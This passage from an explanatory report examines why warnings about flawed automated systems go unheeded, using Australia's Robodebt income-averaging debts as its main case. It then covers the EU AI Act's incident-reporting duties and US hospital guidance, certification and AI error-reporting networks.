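A reporting channel is of little use if the people who receive the warnings can't or won't act on them. Australia's Robodebt scheme is an example, though it didn't use a risk score. From 2015, the government compared welfare recipients' declared income with their annual tax records and automatically raised debts against people who seemed to have been overpaid.

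The method often averaged a person's annual income over the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. Her A$13,000 for the year averages to A$500 a fortnight, so the system would count A$500 as income in each fortnight she was on benefits, and she might get a bill for money she didn't owe. She would then have to find old payslips to prove the bill was wrong.

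Staff who handled these debts could see the problem. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised her concerns with the head of her department in 2017, but the scheme continued. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, after a legal challenge, and in 2020 promised to refund A$721 million. In July 2023, a royal commission, a powerful form of public inquiry, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

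The software was doing what the government wanted, so engineers could not have fixed this by correcting a miscounted field. The government had also budgeted for the expected savings, which gave senior officials a reason not to listen. Reports that question a tool's legality or purpose therefore need to go to someone who doesn't depend on its success and can demand a written answer by a fixed date, such as an auditor or an independent lawyer. Even outside scrutiny doesn't guarantee that the problem will be fixed. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, examined Robodebt in 2017, but averaging continued for more than two years.

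An agency can make staff warnings harder to ignore by counting similar reports. If 40 officers report the same kind of false debt, a manager who treats each one as a separate mistake can correct all 40 debts without fixing the cause. The agency could require a review of the method after, say, five similar reports, whether or not the manager thinks one is needed.

### Legal duties and hospital guidance

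The European Union's AI Act will require some of this for high-risk systems, which include many used in public services and justice. An organisation that uses such a system will have to monitor it according to the provider's instructions. If it has reason to think the system poses a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend its use. It must report a serious incident immediately. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, though that minimum is too short to check a prediction about the next two years.

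These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they will now apply from December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American health systems, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group, published voluntary guidance for American hospitals, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. According to the law firm Duane Morris, it advises hospitals to decide who is responsible for monitoring each tool and to set up a process for reporting errors to their leaders and vendors. Another law firm's summary, Katten's *New Joint Commission Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*,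 adds that hospitals should discuss responsibility for monitoring when they negotiate contracts.

The guidance also encourages hospitals to send "blinded" reports of AI safety events to independent organisations. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), a commentary in the medical journal JAMA, describes these as confidential reports without identifying details, and recommends adding AI incidents to hospitals' existing safety reporting systems. That is sensible, because nurses are more likely to use a familiar form than learn a new one. But a general incident form needs extra fields for the tool's version and output, or AI reports will be too vague to investigate.

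In June 2026, the Joint Commission (2026) launched a voluntary certification for hospitals that use AI responsibly. It covers governance, monitoring and training but doesn't validate individual tools, so a certified hospital could still be using a bad sepsis alert. In late July, Hackensack Meridian Health in New Jersey became the first health system to earn the certification, according to TechTarget's *Inside Hackensack Meridian's first-in-nation Joint Commission AI certification*, which lists voluntary reporting of AI safety events among the requirements.

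Hospitals can also send reports to ECRI, a patient-safety organisation that opened its reporting network to AI errors in August 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). A shared network could reveal that several hospitals have the same fault, which none of them could discover alone. Hospitals still need their own channels because a report without identifying details can't be used to find the affected patients. A hospital should keep the full report, use it to repair the tool and recheck those patients, and send the network a copy with identifying details removed.
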